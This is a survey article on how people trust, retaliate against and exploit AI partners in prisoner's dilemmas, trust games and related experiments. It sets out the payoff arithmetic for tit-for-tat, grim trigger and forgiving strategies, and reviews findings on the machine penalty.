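# Trust violations, opacity and retaliation between people and AI agents

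## Trust, violations and the games used to study them

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study how people come to trust AI agents, and how they respond when an agent lets them down. An AI agent is a software system that chooses its own actions in an interaction, such as a short program with fixed rules, a learning algorithm or a language model. People who have been let down can retaliate, stop relying on the agent, or carry on as if nothing had happened. Much of the research is about which of these they do, and whether the agent can regain their trust through what it says or does afterwards.

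Suppose a person plays fifty rounds of a game against a language model. In each round, both sides choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect, which means benefiting themselves at their partner's expense. In round one the person cooperates and the model defects, so the model gets five points and the person gets none. In round two, defecting would limit the person's losses, and might lead the model to cooperate if it adjusts to its partner's moves. Cooperating again could make sense if the model defected by mistake or as a test, because there are still forty-nine rounds to gain from. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had thirty people play games of this kind against GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model, which the researchers had told to maximise its own score.

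### What trust is, and how it breaks

By cooperating in round one, the person accepted the risk that the model would cause them a loss. This vulnerability is central to how *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people at work. It describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) extends the idea to machines, defining trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Both definitions require vulnerability, though the first describes a readiness to act and the second an attitude. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023)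 pooled 338 works on trust between people and found the same common core, although measures of trust vary considerably between fields.

The definition excludes some things that look like trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a manager would punish the colleague for foul play, so the employee risks very little. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Mayer and colleagues point out that a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees still don't want to bring that boss bad news. A program that defects in every round of a game is predictable in the same way.

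It is less clear whether the definition fits machines at all. Mayer and colleagues meant it for a party whom the trusting person sees as acting with volition. By their definition, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) speak of trust in AI when the user attributes intent to the system, and suggest calling the rest reliance. On that view, one person can trust a piece of software while another merely relies on it.

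Mayer and colleagues name three grounds on which people judge whether a party deserves trust: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the party's skill in a particular domain. An AI tax assistant that applies last year's rates to this year's return fails on ability, even if it drafts letters well. Benevolence is the party's wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit to itself. A shopping agent that steers its user towards whichever seller pays the highest commission fails on benevolence, even if it is very able. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A negotiating agent that agrees in chat to split a gain evenly and then takes all of it fails on integrity. Consistency is not enough for integrity, since an agent that pursues profit at any cost is also consistent.

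Lee and See translate ability into performance (what the automation does) and integrity into process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation). They translate benevolence, an awkward word for software, into purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that), which places any goodwill largely with the designers.

A trust violation is an act or failure that falls short of what the trusting person expected. The same move can violate one person's trust and not another's. A player who was sure the model would defect in round one may be annoyed when it does, but had placed no trust in it. Mayer and colleagues argue that after a bad outcome, people lower their opinion of the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on what they think caused it. An opening defection could lower any of the three. The model may have garbled the rules,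 or it may have been playing for points, as its instructions required in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues. If it had promised to cooperate, the person would probably think first of the broken promise.

### Two games

The fifty-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, and Jiang and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Person cooperates** | 3 points each | Person 0, partner 5 |
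| **Person defects** | Person 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

The person scores more in any given round by defecting, whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same is true for the partner. But if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Over fifty rounds, that is 50 points each instead of 150. Taking turns to exploit each other is also worse than cooperating, since it averages 2.5 points a round. The person's only reason to cooperate in round two is the effect on later rounds, and that would be true even if the model had cooperated in round one.

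The length of the game matters a great deal, and so does what the players know about it. In a one-shot game, the players meet once and cannot reward or punish each other afterwards. In a repeated game, the same two players meet over many rounds, and each can base a move on what happened in the previous round. If both know which round is the final one, however, there is a familiar argument for defecting in every round. Nothing follows the final round, so both should defect there. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the final one, so both should defect there too, and so on back to the start. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) warns that defection can be the best choice even in a repeated dilemma when the number of rounds is known. People do not always reason this way. One of Jiang and colleagues' participants cooperated in the final round and was very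 angry when the model defected.

An indefinitely repeated game has no known last round. After each round there is some chance of another, and if that chance is nine in ten, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Because another round is always possible, the prospect of retaliation or reward still influences players' choices. A strategy such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, can therefore affect how the partner plays.

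A game with many rounds is not a repeated game if players change partners each round. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (the machine penalty is people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine), people played ten rounds, each with a new partner. Someone exploited in the first round could therefore retaliate in the second only against a stranger.

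The prisoner's dilemma is limited as a measure of trust because both players move at once, so a defection doesn't reveal whether the player feared being exploited or hoped to exploit the other. The trust game separates these motives by having the players move in turn. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used a version in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* in which the first player can end the game, leaving both with 30 points, or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Only the first player risks being exploited. The second player already knows what the first did, so their choice shows whether they repay trust but not whether they trust others.

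If the second player shares with probability *p*, a first player who hands over the decision earns 70*p* points on average. This is more than the safe 30 when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. When Americans played other Americans, 74% of first players handed over the decision, and 75% of the second players who got to choose shared.

Another version replaces the yes-or-no choice with an amount. A sender gives away part of a stake, the experimenter triples that part, and the receiver decides how much to return. The amount sent is a graded measure of trust. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that both people and language models sent about half of their points when they played once. The game can also run for many rounds. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), pairs of simulated players played seven.

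### Expecting, rating and doing

Researchers infer trust from a person's predictions, questionnaire answers and behaviour, which often disagree. Lee and See explain why using a model from social psychology: beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from action. In their account, a person takes a risk when trust outweighs the danger they see in the situation, so the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour when the stakes change.

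The games show a starker gap between what people expect of an AI and how they treat it. Karpus and colleagues recorded each player's prediction separately from their choice, and took their American data from an earlier experiment, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021). In the American prisoner's dilemma, 51% of players expected an AI partner to cooperate and 59% expected a human partner to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with the human but only 54% with the AI. The 46% who defected on the AI would seem distrustful from their moves alone, but they expected it to cooperate, and that expectation made defection look so profitable.

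The evidence here for a difference between human and machine partners is fairly weak. It comes from roughly fifty people who faced the AI, it is significant only on a one-sided test, and Japanese players showed hardly any gap (73% and 70%). But the lesson about measurement doesn't depend on that difference, because 29% of the Americans who expected a *human* to cooperate also defected. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that machines may add to this problem, because people can expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to return the favour.

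Questionnaires can also show a difference where behaviour shows none. Jiang and colleagues had each participant play the same GPT-4 Turbo under different labels. People cooperated in 47.5% of rounds when they believed it was a rule-based program and in 47.7% when they knew it was a language model. Asked afterwards which of the two they condemned more for a betrayal, 83.3% picked the language model. The sample was small, and the question forced a choice between two options and concerned blame, which is not quite trust. Men also cooperated more under the language-model label and women more under the rule-based one, which the near-identical averages hide. Still, a researcher with only the questionnaire would have predicted a difference in overall cooperation that was not there.

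Some ratings may not measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues object to experiments that ask people whether they trust a model on some trivial task. Their definition of trust requires the person to be vulnerable, and a person is not vulnerable if they already know the answer or if nothing bad follows from a wrong one.

### Partners and advisers

Two bodies of research bear on these questions. In the games, the machine is a partner with its own payoff, which may conflict with the person's. Karpus and colleagues compare this to a cyclist meeting an automated car in busy traffic, where the car is someone else's tool. In the other body of research, the machine advises or assists by forecasting, diagnosing, navigating or recommending, supposedly in the user's service, and researchers observe whether people follow it. Typical findings there are automation bias, or excessive confidence in automated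 recommendations, and algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few errors.

A result from one line of research may not hold in the other. A defection looks like a choice against the person, so it raises doubts about benevolence or integrity, while a wrong forecast first raises doubts about ability. A player can respond to a defection by defecting, which takes points from the partner. An adviser usually has no points to lose, so although the user can ignore it or switch it off, "retaliation" has no obvious meaning. Trust can also affect behaviour in opposite directions. More confidence in an adviser gives a person more reason to follow it, whereas more confidence that a partner will cooperate raises the number of points a person can expect from defecting (5 if the partner cooperates and 1 if it defects, in the table above).

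These games have a weakness when one player is a machine, because the machine's payoff may not be real. A participant in Jiang and colleagues' study remarked of the supposedly rule-based agent, "It cannot actually obtain money". To a player who thinks this way, exploiting the machine hurts nobody, so the game is no longer a dilemma and the player only has to work out how to collect the most points. Karpus and colleagues tried to guard against this by telling players that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to outcomes much as people are, but it is hard to know how many players believed them.

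### Warranted trust

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and leads people to misuse it. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Undertrust (their word is "distrust") falls short of the system's capabilities and leads people to leave a useful system unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. People can also let a fault in one function lower their trust in the whole system, as when a user stops consulting an assistant about anything because it got one tax question wrong.

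Jacovi and colleagues consider trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a user might trust an accurate model because its interface looks expensive. That trust may be at the right level, but it is unwarranted because it wouldn't fall if the model got worse. One way to test for warranted trust is to measure people's trust, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The warranted part is the part that changes with the model's quality.

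Even well-placed trust will sometimes end in a violation. In the trust game, Karpus and colleagues set their AI to share as often as human second players had, which in the American data meant 75% of the time. First players who let the AI decide would earn 52.5 points on average, compared with a guaranteed 30 if they didn't, but about one in four would get nothing. A player who met this agent repeatedly and refused to trust it again after one such loss would be undertrusting it. If the agent shared only a third of the time, continuing to let it decide would be overtrusting it, and the player would earn nearly 7 points a round less on average than by taking the safe option.

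## How one early defection spreads through a repeated game

When an AI defects in the first of fifty rounds, the players may lose a few points or most of what they could have earned, depending on how they respond to each other. In game theory, a player's strategy is a rule that gives their next move after any possible history of play. Some pairs of strategies return to cooperation within two rounds of a defection, and others never do.

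Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the tit-for-tat strategy famous. Tit-for-tat answers each defection with one defection and resumes cooperating as soon as the partner does. Grim trigger starts by cooperating, but after the first defection it defects for the rest of the game, whatever the partner does.

In the early 1990s, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two more forgiving rules in their models of how cooperation evolves. Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and cooperates with some fixed probability after the other player defects. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different moves. This means a player who has just earned 5 or 3 points repeats the last move, and a player who has just earned 1 or 0 switches.

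### Fifty rounds, one defection

Suppose the AI defects in round one while the person cooperates, and from then on copies the person's previous move. The payoffs are the same as before (5, 3, 1 and 0), so unbroken cooperation would have earned each of them 150 points.

A tit-for-tat person defects in round two because the AI defected in round one. But the AI is also copying the other player's last move, and the person cooperated in round one, so the AI cooperates in round two and gets nothing. They swap roles in round three and keep taking turns exploiting each other until the end. Both finish with 125 points, although after round one each only returns the other's last move.

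If the person plays grim trigger, the first two rounds are the same. From round three the person keeps defecting and the AI copies this, so both earn 1 point a round for the remaining 48 rounds and end with 53 points each.

The person would do much better to ignore the defection. If they cooperate in round two, the AI copies that too, and cooperation continues to the end. The person finishes with 147 points and the AI with 152. The AI gains from its defection, but the person is only 3 points worse off than if the AI had never defected.

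Win-stay-lose-shift also works well if both sides play it. If the AI defects by mistake in round one but otherwise follows the rule, the first moves differ, so both defect in round two. Those moves match, so both cooperate from round three, and the person ends with 145 points and the AI with 150. But a person playing win-stay-lose-shift does badly against the AI that copies. After each round of mutual defection, the person cooperates while the AI copies their last defection, and the pair repeats a three-round cycle until the game ends.

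| Person's strategy | AI after round one | Person's total | AI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the defection | Copies the person | 147 | 152 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Win-stay-lose-shift | 145 | 150 |
| Tit-for-tat | Copies the person | 125 | 125 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Copies the person | 101 | 101 |
| Grim trigger | Copies the person | 53 | 53 |

The order would change if the AI defected in all fifty rounds. A person who always cooperated would then get 0 points, while tit-for-tat and grim trigger would each get 49. In round two, the person doesn't know which kind of AI they are facing.

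### When retaliation deters

In this example retaliation only loses points, because the defection has already happened. But a partner who expects retaliation may not defect in the first place. Whether the threat works depends on how likely the game is to continue. The payoffs are *T* = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, *R* = 3 for mutual cooperation, *P* = 1 for mutual defection and *S* = 0 for cooperating with a defector, and δ is the chance of another round after each one. The players don't know which round will be the last, because if they did, the argument for defecting throughout would apply again.

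A partner facing a grim-trigger player can cooperate for good, which is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ) on average. Or it can defect now, which gives *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = 2/4 = 1/2.

So grim trigger can deter defection in any game that lasts two rounds or more on average.

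Tit-for-tat is a weaker threat, because a defector can win back its partner's cooperation. It gains *T* − *R* = 2 points by defecting. In the next round it cooperates while the tit-for-tat player retaliates, which costs it *R* − *S* = 3 points, and then both cooperate again. The cost comes only if there is a next round, so defection doesn't pay when δ(*R* − *S*) ≥ *T* − *R*, which means

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) = 2/3,

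or an average of three rounds. (Defecting for good against tit-for-tat pays no better than against grim trigger, so the 1/2 condition covers that case.) All this relies on alternating exploitation being worse than cooperation, a condition that *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) gives as *T* + *S* < 2*R*.

Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. The other can retaliate, which starts the alternation of 5s and 0s, or let it pass and go back to earning 3s. By the same arithmetic, retaliating is worthwhile only if δ is at most 2/3. When δ is higher, tit-for-tat deters defection with a threat that the player would be better off not carrying out. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) accordingly note in *Algorithmic Cooperation* that two tit-for-tat players are generally not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where following their strategy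 is always in each player's interest. Two grim-trigger players can be in such an equilibrium.

Win-stay-lose-shift has the opposite problem, because with these payoffs it restores cooperation but does not quite deter defection. It punishes a defection with one round of mutual defection, in which the defector loses *R* − *P* = 2 points, exactly what it gained, so the AI in the table still ends with 150. Deterrence would require δ to be at least 1.

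People do respond to threats of this kind from a machine. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had each participant play 24 games against a program and told them that it used grim trigger. The payoffs (*T* = 120, *R* = 75, *P* = 30) again made cooperation worthwhile only when δ was above 1/2, and the researchers varied δ from 0.1 to 0.7. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at the lowest value to 76% at the highest. But participants did not follow the 1/2 threshold exactly. They opened with cooperation in 48% of games, though it was worthwhile in only a third. And 52% of them cooperated at least once after already defecting in the same game, which could not restore cooperation because the program never cooperates again after a defection. The decision would presumably be harder for someone who had to work out the machine's strategy from its moves.

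### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat is meant to keep the deterrent while avoiding the long alternation. It cooperates after a defection with probability *g*. If *g* is too high, defecting becomes profitable, and a partner can take advantage in two ways. Assume the game is long, so δ is close to 1.

The partner could defect once and then cooperate. It gains *T* − *R*, and with probability 1 − *g* it suffers retaliation and loses *R* − *S*. This doesn't pay as long as *g* ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*). Or the partner could defect in every round, earning *T* whenever the generous player forgives and *P* otherwise. That averages *gT* + (1 − *g*)*P* per round, which is no better than *R* as long as *g* ≤ (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). The most generous safe value is the smaller of the two limits:

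*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

In the fifty-round example, a person who plays this way forgives the AI in round two with probability 1/3, and both players then cooperate for the rest of the game. Otherwise the person defects, the AI copies that defection in round three, and the person faces the same choice in round four. The person retaliates an average of (1 − 1/3)/(1/3) = 2 times before first forgiving the AI. Each retaliation lowers both players' scores by a point, because two rounds of taking turns defecting give each player 5 points, while two rounds of cooperation give each 6. On average, the person ends with about 145 points and the AI with about 150, which is what the AI would have earned if both had cooperated throughout.

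That is 20 points better for the person than tit-for-tat and 2 points worse than ignoring the defection. Someone who was sure that the AI's first move was a one-off should ignore it. Generosity makes sense, despite the small loss, when the person can't be sure.

### Mistakes

Strict reciprocity loses more points when players can make mistakes. Between two tit-for-tat players, one slip starts the alternating defections. A second slip may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to lead to mutual defection, which lasts until someone slips again. If both players are equally prone to slips, then over a long enough game they spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table, however rare the slips are. They average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as if they had chosen each move by tossing a coin. Between two grim-trigger players, the first slip ends cooperation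 permanently.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested how people cope when a partner's move may not be the one intended. The 384 participants, recruited at Harvard, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main version, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew the error rate and saw what their partner had done, but not what the partner had meant to do.

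The researchers measured leniency by how often a player kept cooperating immediately after the partner's first defection. When cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the player, players did this 42% of the time with no errors, 77% with an error rate of 1/16, and 66% with an error rate of 1/8. The difference between 42% and 66% was only marginally significant. Many players wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Players also went back to cooperating after a punishment more often when there were errors, 47% and 32% of the time at those two error rates, compared with 19% without errors.

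Leniency scored well when Fudenberg and colleagues simulated each strategy against the mix of strategies that the players appeared to use. With the same payoffs and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, scored 29.7 points a game. Tit-for-tat scored 29.0, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Tit-for-tat lost very little, probably because so many partners were lenient enough to stop the alternating defections early. Grim trigger lost a lot because it never cooperates again after a defection, however lenient the partner is.

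These results depend on cooperation having a large benefit relative to its cost. When the benefit was only one and a half times the cost, players overlooked a first defection just 17% of the time, and constant defection earned the most. Lenient players can also be exploited, since a partner who defects every other round never triggers retaliation from tit-for-two-tats. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry in an atlas of replications lists one attempt, from 2016, which found a significant effect in the same direction as the original study.

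### What people and learning algorithms play

A person's strategy is hard to identify from their play. Two players who cooperate in every round could be using tit-for-tat, grim trigger or unconditional cooperation, and only a defection would show the difference. In *Strategy choice in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Dal Bó and Frechette avoided this problem by asking participants to design a strategy that would then play in their place. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger were common choices, but win-stay-lose-shift was not, despite its appeal to theorists. Having to write a strategy down hardly changed how participants played.

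The more common method is statistical. Researchers list candidate strategies, assume that each player follows one of them with occasional mistakes, and calculate which mix of strategies makes the recorded moves most likely. The results can't include a strategy that isn't on the list. Fudenberg and colleagues found that if their list contained no randomized strategies, they would misidentify a generous tit-for-tat player as someone who defects only after three defections in a row.

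Kasberger and colleagues used this method to compare people with Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm. In its simplest form, the algorithm keeps a table with four rows, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and two columns, one for each move. Each cell holds an estimate of how many points that move will bring in the long run. After every round, the algorithm adjusts one cell towards the payoff it just received plus its best estimate of what will follow. At first it often moves at random to explore, and later it mostly picks the move with the higher estimate. The researchers trained pairs of algorithms against each other for up to a billion rounds. For the human data, they combined earlier experiments with new sessions involving 240 people.

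People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With a mid-sized reward for mutual cooperation and δ at 0.9, people cooperated 80% of the time and the algorithms 39%. That gap was not statistically significant because the algorithms varied so much from run to run. Algorithms that explored much more during training did slightly better than people in the two versions where cooperation was easiest, and worse or no better in the other ten.

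People and algorithms also punished defection differently. In the four versions of the game most favourable to cooperation, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and close variants of them made up 83% to 95% of people's strategies. Algorithms that trained with a single partner hardly ever learned grim trigger, but some learned win-stay-lose-shift. In the version with the highest reward and the highest δ, 64% learned a previously undocumented strategy, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two algorithms using this strategy alternate each round between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

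Kasberger and colleagues did not have people play against the algorithms, but we can work out how a person playing tit-for-tat would fare against this last one. After a first round of mutual cooperation, the algorithm defects. In the next round the person retaliates and the algorithm defects again. The algorithm then cooperates, but the person is still retaliating for the previous defection. These three rounds then repeat, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player averages 2 points a round. To the person, the algorithm would look like a partner that keeps breaking off cooperation, although it is only following a strategy left over from training.

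Such habits depend heavily on how the algorithm learned. When Kasberger and colleagues trained algorithms in groups of ten with changing partners, the odd strategy disappeared and grim trigger became their main way of sustaining cooperation. Cooperation also fell below 10% in most versions of the game.

### How language models punish

The best-known result on language models comes from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, by Elif Akata and colleagues, in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Some of these games were against a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, as a grim-trigger player would. When told in the instructions that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 retaliated once and went back to cooperating in round three.

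Defecting in every remaining round could reflect a grudge, or it could simply be profit-seeking, since it earns the most against a partner that cooperates whatever happens. The moves alone don't separate the two explanations. The added sentence provides better evidence, because it changed GPT-4's response without changing the payoffs or the program's moves. The human players in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment were likewise more forgiving when they knew that errors were possible.

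*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) also found that cooperation was hard to restore. GPT-4 players, each instructed to be either fair or selfish, played five rounds in pairs. Two fair players cooperated nearly all the time, but the cooperation rate fell below 20% when a fair player was paired with a selfish one. After a round of mutual defection, neither type was likely to cooperate again. But in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all cooperated more than people typically do in the repeated game.

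A language model may also respond poorly to the incentives that set the thresholds for deterrence. In an earlier version of their study, Kasberger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's level of cooperation changed little between games where the chance of another round and the reward for cooperation were high and games where they were low. A person's readiness to retaliate might not deter such a partner from defecting, even in a long game.

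Language models can also defect first for reasons unrelated to strategy. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models read the rules they are given or assume the textbook game. GPT-4o (a 2024 model) never defected in the first round with standard payoffs, but with flipped payoffs it defected in 70% of first rounds, or 35% if it wrote out its reasoning first. In that reasoning, it recognised a prisoner's dilemma without being told and got some of the new payoffs right, but filled in others from the standard version. The first-round defection rate of Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, rose only from 10% to 15% with written reasoning and did not change without it.

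These models are all old now. Newer ones range from almost never cooperating to cooperating most of the time, and cooperation rates have risen at some developers and fallen at others, so GPT-4's severity in 2023 is weak evidence of how a current model would respond to a defection.

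## How people treat a machine partner that has done nothing wrong

A person who defects right after an AI's opening defection may be retaliating, or may have meant to defect whatever the AI did. If 60% of players defect at that point, but 50% would have defected on an AI that had cooperated, retaliation accounts for only ten percentage points. Measuring retaliation therefore requires knowing how people treat a machine that has given them no reason to complain. Many people defect on such a machine anyway, often at higher rates than they would on a person.

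### Telling people that the partner is a machine

One way to measure the machine penalty is to keep the partner the same and change only what people believe about it. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) did this with 698 people recruited online, who each played at least fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. About half played another person, and the rest played a bot running a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told some participants in each half the truth about their partner and misled the others, so some people mistook a bot for a human and others mistook a human for a bot.

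S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with real bots and 41% with real people, mostly because cooperation between people declined during the game while the bots kept it steady. But people who believed they were playing a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, whether or not they were right. Bots therefore received more cooperation than humans when people mistook them for humans, but less when people knew they were bots. Known bots received as much cooperation as humans late in the game only because cooperation between people had fallen so far.

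Some of this gap was provoked. After several rounds, both the bots and the human partners were responding to earlier defections, so some participants may have been facing retaliation for their own. The early rounds are therefore better evidence. In round one, what people believed about their partner made no significant difference. In round two, people who thought they were playing a bot cooperated less, whether it had cooperated or defected in round one. In the researchers' regression for that round, believing the partner was a bot had about half as much weight as the partner's actual first move (coefficients of 0.47 and 0.98). So a study that counted every defection after a bot's defection as retaliation would overstate retaliation considerably.

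The penalty can also reinforce itself by making the bot less cooperative. The S++ algorithm estimates the payoff it can expect, starting at the 3 points for mutual cooperation. As the estimate falls, the algorithm becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. The estimate fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling another 190 people that, according to the data, they would do better if they treated the bot like a human. The advice made no difference, although people who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more.

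How people treat a machine partner seems to depend on whether they know for certain that it is a machine. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf et al., 2025), 2,905 people played five one-shot games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided on the partner's behalf. The researchers combined each participant's choices into an index of how much those choices helped the players earn. The index was 0.69 when people knew they faced a human, 0.65 when they knew they faced ChatGPT, and 0.71 when they couldn't tell. Those who couldn't tell were aware that they might be facing ChatGPT, since they expected others to hand decisions to it. Participants did hand over 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly.

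### Distrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect and want to protect themselves. Or they might expect it to cooperate and take advantage of that, because exploiting a machine doesn't make them feel guilty. Convincing people that a machine will cooperate should help if they distrust it, but might make things worse if they are inclined to exploit it.

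Karpus and colleagues designed the nine experiments in *Algorithm exploitation* to separate these explanations. Each participant played a single game, so nobody could be retaliating for an earlier round. In several of the games, distrust and exploitation should have different effects.

In the trust game, the second player chooses after the first has already taken the risk, so distrust can't affect that choice. As second players, Americans shared with a human first player 75% of the time but with an AI only 34%. First players, who do have to trust their partner, handed the decision to an AI about as often as to a person (78% and 74%).

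In the game of Chicken, both players get 70 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other player gets 20. Someone who expects their partner to defect should cooperate, to get 20 points instead of none, so distrust of an AI should make people more cooperative towards it. But the cooperation rate was 56% with an AI and 69% with a human, and people expected the AI to cooperate slightly more often than a human would.

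In the Stag Hunt, players get 100 points each if both cooperate, a defector always gets 50, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Defecting on a cooperative partner leaves a player 50 points worse off than cooperating, so a self-interested player has reason to defect only if they distrust their partner. Defecting would also appeal to someone who mainly wanted to beat the machine, since they would finish 50 points ahead if it cooperated. Karpus and colleagues found 86% cooperation with humans and 80% with the AI, which was not a significant difference.

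Dvorak and colleagues also used three of these games, with different payoffs. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for a human partner and the second is for an AI.

| Choice | Effect of distrust on cooperation | Effect of exploitation on cooperation | American players, 2021 | ChatGPT experiment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | Lower | None | 74%, 78% | 74%, 62% |
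| Trust game, second player | None | Lower | 75%, 34% | 2.55, 2.35 returned out of 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Lower | Lower | 49%, 36% | 56%, 49% |
| Stag Hunt | Lower | None | 86%, 80% | 76%, 70% |
| Chicken | Higher | Lower | 69%, 56% | Not played |

The second players' choices fit exploitation in both studies, though the effect was far larger in the American one. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation fell by about six points in both studies. Karpus and colleagues had only about a hundred people per group, too few to distinguish such a drop from chance, but Dvorak and colleagues had 1,936 people choose for both kinds of partner, and their drop was highly significant. The American data also contain a hint of distrust. Among people who predicted that their partner would cooperate in the Stag Hunt, 98% cooperated with a human and 91% with the AI, apparently because they were less sure of their prediction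 about the AI.

The results for first players in the trust game are harder to reconcile, because Americans trusted the AI as much as a person and Dvorak and colleagues' participants clearly didn't. What people were told about the machine may explain the difference. The Americans read that their AI was being developed to reason much as people do, while Dvorak and colleagues' participants read that they would face ChatGPT and saw examples of its output. The participants who faced ChatGPT also rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans (2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4). They were partly right, because ChatGPT tended to return little as second player in the trust game, although it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. They couldn't have learned this during the experiment, because they received no feedback between games.

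Two features of the ChatGPT experiment slightly weaken the evidence that participants distrusted ChatGPT. Participants made their choices for a human partner and for ChatGPT one after the other, which may have prompted them to treat the two differently. Cooperating in the Stag Hunt, or trusting in the trust game, also tends to benefit the partner, so people who cared less about ChatGPT's outcome than a human's might do less of both without expecting ChatGPT to behave any worse. Participants did report caring less about equality when ChatGPT was deciding.

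In the trust game, the first player cooperates partly in the hope of gain, so their cooperation isn't pure kindness. Karpus and colleagues designed a game in which one player can help the other with nothing to gain. The first player can end the game or pass the decision on. The second player can then take a safe payoff or pass the decision back, which risks that payoff with no chance of earning more. If the decision comes back, the first player either splits four stars evenly, at 50 cents a star, or keeps all four. When a human had passed the decision back, 43% of first players split the stars. When an AI had, 22% did. Each figure comes from about fifty people, but everyone in the game knew that the partner had taken a risk with nothing to gain. The people who kept all four stars felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI.

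The broader literature also points more towards exploitation. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, in which an artificial partner performed as well as a human one. People behaved less generously towards the artificial partner, and the difference was medium to large (by convention, medium is about 0.5 standard deviations and large about 0.8). Some of these studies used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give the other. The recipient makes no choice, so distrust can't explain a smaller gift. The difference in moral engagement, which includes guilt, was small to medium.

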